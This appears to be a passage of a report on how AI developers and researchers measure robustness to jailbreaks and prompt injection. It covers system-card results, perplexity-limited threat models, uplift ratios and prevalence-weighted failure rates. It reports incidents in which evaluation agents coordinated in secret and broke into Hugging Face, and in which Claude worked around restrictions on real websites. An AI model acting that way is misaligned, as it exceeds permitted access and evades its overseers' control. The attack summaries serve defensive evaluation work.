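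Such reports include only the abuse that a developer notices and chooses to publish. Suppose 900 careless abusers and 100 careful ones use a service, and the developer catches 50% of the careless group and 5% of the careful one. If it reports everyone it catches, its report will cover 455 abusers, of whom five, or about 1%, were careful, although careful abusers make up 10% of the total. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers won't appear in any developer's records.

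Someone is using each method that appears in these reports, so a developer that doesn't test for one of them has a clear gap. A method may be missing from the reports because attackers avoid it or because they use it without being caught. The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues is also dated, because they collected it before AI agents could write and tune attack programs, as the agents in *Claudini* did in 2026. An attacker no longer needs to understand gradients to use them against an open-weight model.

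### What developers report at release

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI already test models with much more than stored prompts. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on single-turn requests, multi-turn conversations, outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 includes mental health tests against simulated adversarial users.

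The table below shows some of the robustness results that developers and outside testers have reported in 2026. Three come from secondhand accounts: a summary of the Claude Fable 5 card by the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Poireault's (2026) news report *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A dash marks a headline result reported without a number of attempts.

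| Model | Kind of attack | Attempts | Who ran or reported it | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Prompt injection benchmark made by Gray Swan | – | Anthropic | Best result so far on this benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive prompt injection | 200 per scenario | Anthropic, through Digital Applied | 0.41% success, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, new classifier | One known jailbreak technique | – | Poireault | Blocked in over 99% of cases |
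| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Single-turn and multi-turn harmful requests | – | Anthropic | Somewhat worse than recent models in one turn, about the same as Mythos 5 over many |
| GPT-5.5, cyber safeguards | Human-led, including multi-turn agent tasks | – | UK AI Security Institute, through Digital Watch | One jailbreak worked on every malicious query supplied |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed jailbreaks, longer interactions and new automated attacks | – | OpenAI, with some outside testing | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
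| GPT-6 Astra, cyber requests | OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests | – | OpenAI | Refuses 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gemini 4 Argon, filters off | Adaptive prompt injection by a swarm of agents | Up to 320 per scenario | Kurakin and colleagues | Succeeded in 34% of scenarios |

The Gemini row comes from a research paper rather than a release report. Google's own October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, includes a test of a different threat, and reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to.

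Claude Fable 5's 0.41% shows why a headline needs to define its percentage. If 0.41% of scenarios fell to an attacker with 200 attempts each, the model is very hard to attack in this setting. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, and every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56% of the time.

The "over 99%" figure for Fable 5's new classifier covers a single jailbreak technique, which Poireault reports had prompted US export controls. It makes sense to test a fix against the attack that made it necessary, but the result provides little evidence about other techniques. It would be a mistake to read the figure as the share of all jailbreaks that the classifier blocks.

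Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 support running both single-turn and multi-turn tests, because only the single-turn results got worse. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, so testing the model without them would have made that product look less safe than it was. Safeguards create a larger difference, by design, between Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so a robustness result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

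OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate means GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for its predecessor. The rate may understate the finished product's safety, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for abuse after the fact, but it may overstate the model's resistance to attackers who invent new methods. OpenAI tried to address this with new automated attacks, but these came from its own internal attackers, which it may have trained Astra against, as it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

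Outside testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed. The UK AI Security Institute used both manual and automated methods to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers as a result. The institute is still testing models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its work among the topics in the latest Claude card.

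Some headline claims depend on how the developer defines a successful jailbreak. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Three months earlier, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may have been right, since people use "jailbreak" for anything from a rude reply to reliable help with a cyberattack. But outsiders can't check a claim that no serious jailbreak exists unless they know what counts as one and how hard the testers looked.

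### Failures without an outside attacker

Two disclosures in 2026 involved harm that no attacker had asked for. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They seem to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

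*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its operators had not intended. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

A fixed single-turn test could have shown whether either model would refuse a direct request to break into a website. It could not have shown 1,200 agents coordinating, because it involves one model and one reply. It also could not have shown what Claude does when it meets a restriction in the middle of a real task. To observe that, an evaluator would have to give an agent a long task, put an obstacle in its way and record what it did. A program could run this longer test repeatedly, so the fixed test is limited more by having a single turn than by being automated.

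Neither incident contradicts a low jailbreak rate, because these agents misbehaved without a malicious user.

### Tests that assume too strong an attacker

Some tests overstate danger by assuming a kind of attacker that products rarely face. Many automated jailbreaks contain gibberish that a simple filter could reject, and some take far more computing than others. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, a 2024 workshop talk, addressed this by limiting how strange an attack's text could look and how much computing the attacker could use.

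The talk's measure of strangeness is perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | the few tokens before it) )

The probabilities *p* come from an N-gram model, which counts how often short sequences occur in a trillion-token collection of text. Perplexity, the score calculated from these probabilities, is low for ordinary sentences and high for gibberish. Because the measure doesn't depend on any particular language model, researchers can apply the same limit to attacks on different targets. An attack qualifies only if its perplexity and total computing both stay under fixed limits.

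The methods mostly succeeded without these limits, but under them even the most effective ones, carefully adapted to the new rules, had trouble exceeding a 40% success rate against safety-trained models. The talk concludes that models in a realistic chat are less vulnerable than people had believed.

That is a fair correction to results for attacks that produce gibberish, but 40% is still a high rate for anyone relying on the model to refuse. The limits also constrain programs more than people, whose messages are usually fluent and take almost no computing to write. In Li, Han and colleagues' 2024 study, human attackers succeeded on 52% to 88% of requests, depending on the defense. Users can also type gibberish into any chat service whose developer doesn't filter it.

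A test can also overstate danger if the attacker could have found the same help with a web search, the criticism that Sinha and colleagues repeated. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift, the help that the AI adds, with the ratio

*U* = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it)

Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmful task with ordinary tools. If 12% can do it with a jailbroken model, *U* is 1.2, and if 50% can, *U* is 5. The jailbreak's success rate might be 100% in both cases. Vaccaro and colleagues also want to test the AI alone, to see whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answers. Real weapons work would be dangerous and unethical, so such studies need harmless substitute tasks, and researchers have to show that performance on the substitutes predicts performance on the real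 tasks.

Anthropic has moved in this direction. The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are participants' opinions, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues call for a comparison with people who work without AI. None of the participants' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a model can save people a great deal of time without giving them a workable plan.

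### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Benchmarks usually give every type of harmful request a weight that has nothing to do with how often people make it. Yu and colleagues, whose audit found that most safety benchmarks report only pass-or-fail shares, propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries in the category. The result estimates the share of all queries that are in the category and that the model doesn't refuse. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

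Two of their four printed results don't follow from the formula. The table gives the printed values in failures per million queries, along with the recomputed values.

| Category | Not refused | Share of all queries | Printed, per million | Recomputed, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 11,500 | 1,533 |
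| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 1,200 | 9,014 |

The printed value for violence can't be right, because only 7,900 queries in a million concern violence. Swapping the last two printed values would bring them closer to the formula's results but wouldn't make them match. The correction moves sexual content ahead of violence as the category with the most failures.

The error does not invalidate the proposal. The model's failure rate for violence is about nine times its rate for self-harm, but the calibrated frequency for violence is about 140 times that for self-harm. A developer who wants to reduce how many bad replies ordinary users see would learn more from the last column than from the refusal rates. OpenAI does something related in its GPT-5.6 system card, where it uses simulated deployment to forecast how the amount of disallowed content would change.

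The calibrated figure still doesn't measure harm, because it leaves out severity. The formula also assumes that users word their requests much like those in the benchmark, and that every reply except a refusal is a failure.

Prevalence is a poor measure of the risk from rare, determined attackers. Suppose a service gets a billion queries a day, and ten of them come from one person seeking instructions for a weapon. If the model fails on 1% of these attempts, the calibrated frequency is one in ten billion, which looks negligible beside any figure in the table. But if the attempts are independent, that person has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within ten days, and one success may be enough.

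Such requests are also hard to count. If a developer examines a million randomly chosen queries and finds none, the true share could still be as high as about three per million at 95% confidence. On the same service, that would be 3,000 queries a day. Determined attackers also adapt to safeguards, so the prevalence can change when a developer blocks one kind of request and leaves another open. A developer would learn more about these attackers from cost estimates like FAR.AI's, combined with an estimate of the damage one successful attack could do.
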